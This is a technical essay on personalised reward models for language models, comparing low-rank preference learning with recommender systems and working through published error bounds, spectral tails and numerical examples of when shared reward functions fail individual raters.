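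The reason is partly geometric. One dimension allows only two rankings of the catalogue, one the reverse of the other. Two dimensions allow at most 12 of the 24 possible orders of four items. In general, *d* dimensions allow at most *n*^(2*d*) rankings of *n* items, so someone whose order is not among them gets a ranking that suits other people better. In the first section, the best two-dimensional approximation likewise served four of the five raters well but discarded most of E's preferences.

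Ohsaka and Togashi also simulated what happens when a system learns from its own recommendations. They trained a model on half of each person's history, used it to recommend 50 items to each person, added the recommended items that appeared in the hidden half to the training data, and retrained it. On films, models with 128 and 256 dimensions did worse than one with 64 in the first round but better in later ones. The smaller model kept collecting data on the same popular items, so it learned little about less common tastes. A standard test would have favoured the smaller model because it covers only the first round. Something similar could happen if a low-rank reward model were used to choose which responses people compare next.

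### Do all large tables have low rank?

*Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?* gives a mathematical reason, which has little to do with taste, that large tables can also be close to low rank. The paper defines the ε-rank of a table as the smallest rank that can match every entry to within ε. If the entries depend smoothly on hidden traits of the rows and columns, the ε-rank grows at most logarithmically with the number of rows and columns, however many traits there are. Going from a thousand people and a thousand pairs of responses to a million of each would roughly double this bound.

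The proof uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a linear map can take a set of points into a space with far fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. Each entry of a table is the dot product of a vector for its row and a vector for its column, and the map nearly preserves these products too. The mapped vectors therefore give a table of lower rank with similar entries.

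A simpler theorem in the same paper covers any *n* × *n* table *X*, smooth or not. A table of rank

*r* = 72 log(2*n* + 1) / ε²

can match every entry of *X* to within ε times its largest singular value. For ε = 0.1, this is less than the full rank only if *n* exceeds about 87,000. For a million rows and columns, it gives a rank of about 104,000.

How well a low-rank table fits depends on how error is measured. Suppose a million people each care about one thing, and no two care about the same one. The table has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so all its singular values equal one. By the theorem, a table of rank 104,000 can match every entry to within 0.1. Yet any table of that rank misses at least 89% of the variation, measured by squared error as in a spectrum. Small errors in a trillion cells add up, so a low-rank table can match every entry closely even when the original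 has a very large spectral tail.

The claim that the number of hidden traits doesn't matter is in dispute, and Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, identifies several misconceptions about it. The proof has a possible weakness. Compressing the vectors introduces an error proportional to their squared lengths. For a general smooth function, these vectors hold the terms of a polynomial approximation, and the proof's smoothness condition allows their squared lengths to grow exponentially with the number of traits. The rank needed for a given accuracy could then grow too.

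Rewards that are linear in the features avoid this problem, because the log-odds are already products of a person's coefficient vector and a feature difference, but the rank that the lemma guarantees is still high. Suppose the vectors are short enough that no log-odds can exceed 2, and we accept errors of up to 0.5 in the log-odds, which can turn a 50% chance into 62%. For a million people and a million pairs, the lemma then guarantees an approximation with a rank of about 16,700. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, the rank is already at most 4,096 without any approximation.

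If the argument held with much smaller constants, almost any large population would have approximately low-rank rewards, and we could learn nothing from a good low-rank fit about how many tastes people have. The fit might not help with personalisation either, because it can match most entries closely and still leave out all the disagreement between people. In the earlier example, the shared reward contributed log-odds of about 1, and personal departures contributed about 0.3, spread over 50 dimensions. If the departures follow a bell curve, giving everyone just the shared reward would match about 90% of the entries to within 0.5.

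### How far the analogy with language models holds

Recommenders work from a fixed catalogue. The average Netflix film has nearly 6,000 ratings, so a model can learn a film's factors from the ratings alone, including qualities that no description of the film would mention. Language models write new responses each time, and almost no response in PRISM has ratings from more than one person. A reward model therefore has to infer a response's factors from its text, and it can't represent a taste for anything its features leave out. This would make the rank look lower than in a recommender even if people's tastes were equally varied. But a text-based model can apply what it learns from one response to similar ones.

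Recommender datasets differ from language-model preference datasets more in the number of people and how often they judge the same items than in the amount of data per person. Netflix customers supplied about 200 ratings each on average and people in the MovieLens 20M data 73, while the median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. By the threshold formula used earlier, a dimension is detectable in the Netflix data if it shifts the chance that someone likes a film by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for one language of Community Alignment. At most about 1,100 dimensions could be visible at once at the Netflix threshold, and about 25 at the Community Alignment threshold. The formula assumes that people rate a random selection of items, which they don't. Still, the gap is wide enough that recommender data could reveal hundreds of dimensions where language-model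 data would show none of them.

People also seem to agree more about the quality of language models' responses than about the quality of songs. Recommending the most popular songs to everyone gives a recall of 0.043, about an eighth of what EASE achieves. Doing the same with films gives about two-fifths of the best score in the table above. On Community Alignment, by contrast, the shared reward predicted people's choices as well as any personalised version that Eldagla and colleagues tried. These measures aren't equivalent, since picking 20 songs out of 41,140 depends on much finer distinctions than choosing between two responses. A weak dimension of preference that helps to find the right songs might rarely change which of two responses someone prefers.

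Exposure is the most serious reason to doubt that the high ranks in recommender data reflect taste. The song data record what people listened to, and people can only listen to what they come across. Hu, Koren and Volinsky note in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that such records contain little evidence of what people dislike. Two listeners with identical tastes may have different histories because they grew up in different countries or decades, and a model needs extra dimensions to predict those histories. Exposure matters much less in a comparison because the rater sees both responses, although people still choose which prompts to write.

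However, exposure is unlikely to explain everything. The Netflix Prize involved predicting the star ratings people gave to films they had chosen to rate, which depend far more on opinion than on exposure. There too, accuracy kept improving well beyond the first hundred factors.

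## How the error bounds change when preferences are only approximately low-rank

The recommender data suggest that people's tastes have a long tail of weak dimensions. The main error guarantees for personalised reward models assume there is no tail. If there is one, a model with a fixed number of shared functions has some error that more data can't remove, and the best number of functions depends on how many comparisons each person makes.

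### Guarantees for exact low rank

Suppose *N* raters each make *n* comparisons, responses have *d* features, and the model has *k* shared reward functions. Park and colleagues bound the loss, meaning how much less reward a person gets from the responses the method chooses than from the best ones available. They make four assumptions:

1. Every rater's reward is exactly a mix of *k* shared functions.
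2. The raters' weights cover all *k* dimensions about evenly. Formally, the square of the *k*th singular value of the table of weights is at least a constant times *N*/*k*.
3. The comparisons determine the shared functions, except for rotations of the basis.
4. There are enough comparisons for the covariances of the feature differences to be within 10% of their true values.

When the shared functions are linear in the features, the bound on the squared loss is, apart from constants and logarithms,

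*C*² × (*k*²/*n* + *k*²*d*/(*Nn*))

where *C* depends on how much the chosen responses differ from those in the comparisons. The first term is the cost of learning a person's weights, and the second is the cost of learning the shared functions, which falls as more raters join.

The bound for an unseen user has the same form, but it assumes that user's reward is also a mix of the same *k* functions. Park and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a squared loss below about *k*/*n*. Their own bound is higher by a factor of *k*, and they leave closing that gap to future work.

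For linear functions, satisfying the fourth assumption takes about *d* comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The method checks its fit on each rater's own comparisons, so the assumption seems to require that many from every rater, which low rank is supposed to make unnecessary.

Lee and colleagues get a bound without the extra factor of *k*. Their reward matrix has a row for each item of background information instead of each rater, and they show that the squared loss is at most about

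(*rows* + *d*) × *k* / (total comparisons)

If the background information is simply the rater's identity, there are *N* rows and *Nn* comparisons, and the bound becomes *k*/*n* + *kd*/(*Nn*).

This result also requires exact low rank and a starting estimate close to the true matrix. Lee and colleagues suggest getting this estimate by fitting the matrix without limiting its rank, which works if there are enough comparisons. But when each row is a rater, this means fitting a separate model to each person, and people rarely supply enough data for that.

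The same saving appears in reinforcement learning with many users. Nagaraj, Kowshik and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-User Reinforcement Learning with Low Rank Rewards*, study users who share an environment but have different rewards. If the rewards have constant rank, the total data needed grows in proportion to *N* + *d*, instead of *Nd*² for learning about each user separately.

### Adding the spectral tail

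To calculate what changes when the rank is only approximate, assume for simplicity that raters report reward gaps as numbers, with random noise of variance 1, and that the feature differences are uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The average squared error in a rater's coefficients then equals the average squared error in the reward gaps.

In a least-squares fit, the squared errors in the fitted gaps add up to about 1 for each free parameter. A reward matrix of rank *k* has about *k*(*N* + *d*) free parameters, so dividing by the *Nn* comparisons gives an average error of *k*/*n* + *kd*/(*Nn*), the same expression as in Lee and colleagues' bound. The model also misses all the variation beyond its first *k* dimensions. If σⱼ is the *j*th singular value of the true reward matrix, the total is

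error ≈ *k*/*n* + *kd*/(*Nn*) + (σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …)/*N*

Fitting a separate model to each rater takes *Nd* parameters and leaves nothing out, so its error is *d*/*n*.

Adding the *j*th dimension removes σⱼ²/*N* from the last term and adds 1/*n* + *d*/(*Nn*) to the others. The dimension is therefore worth including only if its variation per rater, σⱼ²/*N*, exceeds that increase, so the best *k* depends on the data as well as on people's preferences.

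Learning is harder than the formula implies. The formula omits logarithmic factors and the extra margin needed for a guarantee that holds with high probability. It also assumes that the model finds the *k* strongest directions, although directions close to the noise threshold are hard to locate.

The largest omission is that people make choices instead of reporting numbers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a choice carries *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about the reward gap, where *p* is the chance of choosing the first response. That is a quarter of a unit at even odds and less when the choice is more predictable. The first two terms should therefore be at least four times as large, as if *n* were divided by four or more, while the tail stays the same.

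The published bounds are much more pessimistic because they use the least informative comparison possible. Park and colleagues' definitions multiply the error from estimating the user weights by up to 91 if rewards range from −1 to 1, and by up to about 164,000 if they range from −3 to 3. The bounds therefore indicate how error changes with *k*, *n* and *N*, but they can't predict its size.

### A worked example

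Suppose there are 1,000 raters and 64 features, and the squared length of a rater's coefficient vector averages 1. The typical reward gap is then 1, so a rater has a 73% chance of choosing the response with the higher reward. A model that predicts even odds for every pair would have an error of 1.

Each dimension adds 0.01 + 0.00064 = 0.01064 to the error with 100 comparisons per rater, and 0.1064 with ten comparisons per rater. The table shows the best rank and the resulting error for four populations that have the same total variation but spread it differently.

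| How the variation is spread | Best *k*, *n* = 100 | Error | Best *k*, *n* = 10 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally over five dimensions | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.53 |
| Falling as 1/*j*² | 7 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Falling as 1/*j* | 19 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Equally over all 64 dimensions | Separate models | 0.64 | 0 | 1.00 |

For example, if the variation falls as 1/*j*, the first 19 dimensions hold 74.8% of it. The error at *k* = 19 is 0.20 from estimation (19 × 0.01064) plus 0.25 from the tail. In the last row, with 100 comparisons, every dimension is worth learning and there is no smaller subspace to find, so separate models do best. With ten comparisons, separate models would have an error of 6.4, so ignoring personal differences altogether is better.

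A high-rank population can be easier to learn than a low-rank one if a few dimensions hold most of its variation. With ten comparisons each, the second population has a lower error than the first, even though its rank is 64 and the first population's is five. The second population's first two dimensions hold 77% of its variation, and the model can leave out the rest.

When each comparison is a yes-or-no choice at even odds, 100 real comparisons count as about 25 in the formula. The four errors become 0.21, 0.29, 0.73 and 1.00, and the best ranks are 5, 3, 4 and 0. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, so real datasets are closer to the right-hand columns than to the left-hand ones.

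Recruiting more raters helps little here, because learning the shared functions accounts for only 6% of the error that each dimension adds. With 100 comparisons per rater, even unlimited raters would only reduce the error in the third row from 0.45 to 0.44. But with 4,096 features instead of 64, learning the functions would add about four times as much error as learning the weights, and extra raters would help a lot.

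Suppose a researcher believes the rank is five and keeps *k* = 5 no matter how much data they collect. If the variation in dimension *j* is actually proportional to 1/*j*, the first five dimensions hold 48% of the total variation, and the other 52% remains as error.

| Comparisons per rater | Five shared functions | Best rank for the data | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 6.40 |
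| 100 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Unlimited | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |

Separate models for each rater become more accurate than the five-function model at about 114 comparisons per rater. At 1,000 comparisons, the five-function model's error is eight times as large as theirs. A benchmark with 20 or 50 comparisons per person could therefore favour a low-rank model that would be a poor choice for someone who uses a system every day for a year.

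A penalty on large weights, as in the recommender models, can shrink dimensions instead of keeping or dropping them whole. When the spectrum is flat, a good penalty is more useful than a low rank. For the population with 64 equal dimensions, separate models with the best such penalty would have an error of 0.39 at 100 comparisons and 0.86 at ten, compared with 0.64 and 1.00 in the first table.

### Theorems for nearly low-rank matrices

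Statisticians have proved versions of this trade-off for several kinds of data. *Estimation of (near) low-rank matrices with noise and high-dimensional scaling* (Negahban and Wainwright, 2009) covers both exactly and approximately low-rank matrices. Its method minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the singular values, so the data determine the rank of the estimate. One of its examples is multi-task regression, in which many related prediction problems share a few underlying features, much as raters share a few reward functions.

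The main condition is that when the matrix changes in any direction that matters to the proof, the predicted observations must change by at least a fixed proportion of that change. Comparisons between very similar responses could violate this condition.

*Restricted strong convexity and weighted matrix completion* (2010) shows how the tail slows learning. It measures closeness to low rank by raising each singular value to a power *q* between 0 and 1 and adding up the results. When *q* is 0, the sum counts the non-zero singular values, so it equals the rank. A larger *q* allows a longer tail. Ignoring logarithms, the squared error falls in proportion to *n*^(−(1 − *q*/2)), where *n* is the number of observations. Halving the squared error takes twice as much data when *q* is 0, about 2.5 times as much when *q* is 0.5 and four times as much when *q* is 1. The proof uses an effective rank that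 balances estimation error against the tail, as in the calculation above.

The worked example follows the same pattern. With exact rank five, ten times as many comparisons cut the error by a factor of ten. When the variation falls as 1/*j*², the singular values fall as 1/*j*, which is roughly the case *q* = 1. The theorem then predicts that the error will fall by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and in the table it falls by 3.0. When the variation falls as 1/*j*, the tail is too heavy for the theorem to be much use, and the error only halves.

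These two papers assume numerical observations. Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012), in *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, prove comparable results for yes-or-no answers, including those where the probability of a yes follows a logistic curve. They show that a *d* × *d* table of rank *r* can be recovered accurately from a number of answers proportional to *rd*, which is a fixed multiple of *r* per person. Their method limits the sum of the singular values rather than the rank itself, so it also covers tables whose singular values decay gradually.

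The method works only if people's answers are noisy. If everyone always chose the response with the higher reward, the answers would reveal only the sign of each reward gap. Even with every cell filled in, very different rank-one tables could produce the same answers. Noise makes it possible to estimate the size of the gap, because people change their minds more often when the gap is small. This problem affects the simulated users who always chose the higher-scoring response, since their choice on any single pair doesn't show how strong the preference was.

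Davenport and colleagues also tested their method on film ratings. They reduced each 1-to-5 rating to a yes or no, and the method still predicted better than a standard one that used the full ratings. So yes-or-no data need not be a serious handicap. But their table has a column for each film and uses no text, so we can't infer from this result how well a reward model would transfer to new responses.

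The most direct result for personalised reward models comes from Liu and colleagues, who analyse the shared adapters described earlier. If each person's parameters form a single column, their average squared loss is bounded, apart from constants and logarithms, by

*k*/*n* + *kd*/(*Nn*ν) + (1/ν) × √(tail/*N*)

plus a term in *k*/(*n*ν) that comes from counting everyone's weights. Here the tail is the sum of the squared singular values after the *k*th, and ν is the square of the *k*th singular value divided by *N*. The parameters in question are departures from a starting model. If that model already captures what people have in common, the tail contains only disagreement.

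The last term doesn't shrink as people make more comparisons, but it vanishes if the rank is exactly *k*. The bound therefore supports the qualitative result, though it overstates the size of the effect when the spectrum decays smoothly. In the example with 1/*j* decay and five functions, ν is 0.042. If we set the constants to one, the last term is 17, whereas the calculation above gives 0.52.

The proof measures the angle between the estimated subspace and the best one. When the *k*th and next dimensions are almost equally strong, the data can't determine which belongs in the subspace, so the angle may be large. Choosing the wrong one hardly affects the predictions, though, because it captures nearly as much variation.

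Liu and colleagues describe a large ν as a sign of low diversity, while Park and colleagues call almost the same condition diversity. Both papers require all *k* shared dimensions to be strong, but Liu and colleagues stress that the remaining dimensions are weak by comparison, while Park and colleagues stress that people differ along all *k*.

A tail can cause a similar problem in Lee and colleagues' analysis. Their method rotates the matrix to align with the estimated subspace, then discards the block that should be close to zero. When the matrix is exactly low-rank, that block shrinks as the estimate improves. Otherwise, part of the tail stays in the block, and the error bound multiplies it by a factor that grows with the size of the matrix. The factor is about 36 when the rank is five and the rows and columns total 1,064. The bound probably overestimates the error here too, but it shows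 that the method's guarantee depends heavily on getting the rank right.

Park and colleagues' bound for clustered users has a term similar to the tail. This term measures how much the people in a cluster differ from the cluster as a whole. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce it, although using more clusters can. The bound also takes a fourth root, so where estimation error dominates, halving the guaranteed loss could take 16 times as many comparisons.

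### People whose tastes lie outside the shared subspace

Because the tail can fall unevenly on individuals, the bound for a single person in Liu and colleagues' paper has an extra term, the squared distance between that person's true parameters and the best low-rank approximation to them. For an unseen user who makes *n* comparisons, the error is roughly

*k*/*n* + the squared part of their coefficient vector outside the subspace

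plus any error in the subspace itself. More comparisons reduce only the first term.

For example, rater E from the first section cares only about technical detail, so E's coefficient vector is (0, 0, 1). Suppose the shared functions come from raters A to D, whose coefficient vectors all lie on one plane. The closest point on that plane to E's vector is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), a weak version of rater C's taste. The squared distance between them is 0.67, so two-thirds of the squared length of E's vector lies outside the plane.

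Even that minimum requires comparisons that vary evenly in all three features. In the earlier example, E answered only two kinds of question, and the fit returned C's full vector, (1, 1, 1). Its squared distance from E's vector is 2, three times the minimum. An estimate of no preferences at all would have been closer to E's true taste. When someone's taste doesn't fit the subspace, the error in the estimate depends on which questions they were asked.

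A system could avoid this by letting a person's estimated reward leave the subspace once that person has supplied enough data. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) develops methods of this general kind. Duan and Wang warn there that when tasks differ too much, learning them together can be worse than learning them separately. Their methods use any similarity between tasks without requiring its strength to be known in advance, and limit the influence of outlying tasks. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (2023) studies a closely related problem, where tasks have similar but not identical representations.

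The formula gives a rough rule for when to estimate a person's taste outside the shared subspace. An estimate confined to the subspace misses the part of their taste that lies outside it. An unrestricted estimate includes that part but has another *d* − *k* coefficients to fit, which adds error of (*d* − *k*)/*n*. With 64 features and five shared functions, the added error is 5.9 at ten comparisons, 0.59 at 100 and 0.06 at 1,000. If the average squared length of a coefficient vector is 1, hardly anyone should get an unrestricted estimate after ten comparisons, and only people with very unusual tastes should get one after 100. After 1,000, most people probably should if the population has a substantial tail. How much of a person's taste lies outside the subspace is unknown, but the system can test both models on held-out comparisons.

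The raters who train the model also limit what it can learn about other people. Suppose tastes vary equally in all 64 dimensions and only 20 people supply training data, as in the TL;DR experiments. Even if we knew their coefficients perfectly, they would span only 20 dimensions, and on average 69% of a new person's taste would lie outside those dimensions.

Barreto and colleagues prove a more general result about a limited number of raters. They bound the difference between a model's average loss on the training data and its average loss over the whole population. If *m* raters each supply *n* comparisons, then with probability 1 − δ the difference is at most

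[*g* + √(*g*² + 18*gm*(*W*/*n* + *B*))] / (3*m*), where *g* = ln(2/δ)

*W* is the variance of the loss across one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters, and *B* is the variance between raters in their average loss. The loss is log loss scaled to lie between zero and one. As *n* grows, *W*/*n* shrinks toward zero but *B* remains, so the bound approaches a limit that only more raters can lower.

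For example, let *W* be 0.04, *B* be 0.01 and δ be 5%. With 20 raters, the bound can't fall below 0.15, however many comparisons each rater answers. With 1,000 raters, it can't fall below 0.01. The next table shows three ways to divide a budget of 10,000 comparisons.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

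Barreto and colleagues conclude that the bound favours having as many raters as comparisons, with one comparison from each, although they accept that this may not be practical. But the bound only limits the gap between the training loss and the population's loss, and both could still be high. As explained earlier, a single comparison from each rater can't reveal how people differ, so the training loss on such a dataset would accurately estimate the population's loss for a model that hadn't learned anyone's taste.

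This floor also differs from the one caused by the tail. Recruiting more people lowers the floor in Barreto and colleagues' bound, but it doesn't lower the 0.52 in the worked example, because the five functions would still be too few.

A second result bounds how far the trained model falls short of the best model of its kind. This bound grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could produce. Models that distinguish between people therefore need more data, and they have no advantage if everyone has the same taste. When people disagree, the best personalised model may improve on the best single-reward model by enough to justify the extra data.

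### Whether raters must differ in the ways that matter

Park and colleagues require raters to cover every shared dimension. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, argues that raters need to cover only those that can change which response is best for someone. Kang studies a system that repeatedly offers a user several responses, records the user's favourite and refits its model. Regret is the total reward that users lose because the system's top-ranked response isn't the best one for them.

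Suppose we change the shared functions so that the *k* scores of a response shift by a vector *g*. For a user with weights λ, the response's reward changes by λ·*g*. The average of (λ·*g*)² over users measures how visible the change is in people's choices. Kang's diversity condition requires this average to stay above some positive minimum for every change that would give some user the wrong top response while leaving everyone's weights almost the same. The condition holds if the users' weights span all *k* dimensions, but it can also hold when they don't.

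When the condition holds, Kang proves that total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. When it fails, every method in a broad class has regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The logarithm grows slowly, doubling between a thousand rounds and a million.

Ratings from A to D give no information about tastes outside the plane that their own tastes lie in. This does no harm while those four are the only users, but it becomes a problem when E joins and needs a response that none of them would choose.

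However, the theorem's other assumptions seem to rule out the case in which diversity fails. Kang assumes that rewards vary continuously over a bounded set of models, and that everyone's best response beats the runner-up by at least a fixed amount. If diversity failed, there would be two models that gave every user almost identical rewards but different top responses. But if the rewards differ by less than half of the fixed amount, the top responses must be the same. Diversity should therefore always hold in Kang's setting, and the lower bound would never apply. This would also explain why the paper's guarantee for data collected in advance doesn't list diversity as an assumption.

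The upper bound on regret can also be very high. It depends on how much worse a wrong model fits the choices, on average, than the right one. If their average log losses differ by 0.01, each comparison involves two responses, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the constant in the theorem for data collected in advance makes the bound uninformative until there are millions of comparisons.

In Kang's simulation, with ten users and ten shared functions, regret levelled off within 200,000 rounds, so learning can be much faster than the theorem guarantees. But the simulation included only a population that Kang considered diverse, so it doesn't show what happens without diversity. The diversity measure also adds up variation over all dimensions, so the total could be large even if users don't differ at all along one of them.

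Kang's proofs also assume that every reward is exactly a mix of the shared functions. They show when those functions can be learned from users, but they don't cover users whose preferences no mix of the functions can represent.

### From reward error to worse responses

An error in a language model's reward model matters to users only if it changes which responses they see.

Suppose a system scores two responses and shows the higher-scoring one, and true reward gaps follow a bell curve with a typical size of 1, as in the worked example. With exact rank five and 100 comparisons per rater, the error of 0.05 makes the system pick the worse response 7% of the time. Mistakes are most common when the responses are nearly equal, so the user loses only about 3% of what a perfect system would gain over a random choice. With five functions, 1/*j* decay and unlimited data, the error of 0.52 makes the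 system pick the worse response 26% of the time, and the user loses 31% of that gain.

The user loses the same percentage of the possible gain whether the system chooses the best of two responses or the best of 16, as long as the responses come from the same source. The possible gain is larger with 16, so the user loses more in absolute terms.

The bounds have to cover a harder case, in which training changes the kind of response that the language model writes. Park and colleagues handle this with the factor *C*, called the concentrability coefficient. It compares the error on the new responses with the typical error on the comparisons used for training:

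loss ≤ *C* × √(average squared error in reward gaps)

In the simplest case, *C* is at most the square root of the largest ratio between how often the trained model gives a response and how often that response appeared in the comparisons. If the trained model always gives a response that made up 1% of the data, *C* can be as high as 10. With an error of 0.05, the bound then guarantees only that the loss is below 2.3, which is more than twice the typical reward gap.

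The square root also means that halving the guaranteed loss takes four times as many comparisons. Liu and colleagues summarise their result by saying that a loss of ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, but the square root in their theorem implies 1/ε².

Kang gets a more optimistic result by assuming a minimum gap between the best response and the runner-up. If every estimated reward is off by less than half that gap, the system always picks the best response and the loss is zero. A tail of weak tastes would then cause no loss, provided it never changed anyone's best response. But language models can produce many nearly identical responses, so a fixed minimum gap seems unlikely. Kang argues that people can't perceive very small differences in quality, so we may treat such responses as equal.

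Park et al., Lee et al. and Liu et al. all use pessimism to guard against errors. They keep a set of reward functions that are consistent with the data, then choose responses that do well even under the least favourable function in the set. This makes the system less likely to choose unusual responses whose reward it can't estimate well.

Pessimism doesn't protect someone whose taste lies outside the shared subspace if every function in the set lies inside it. After enough comparisons with E, the set would shrink around one-third of C's taste, and the system would predict with high confidence that E likes long, warm answers. Liu and colleagues' bound allows for this by including the tail and the individual's distance from the subspace, but their method can't measure either for a particular person.
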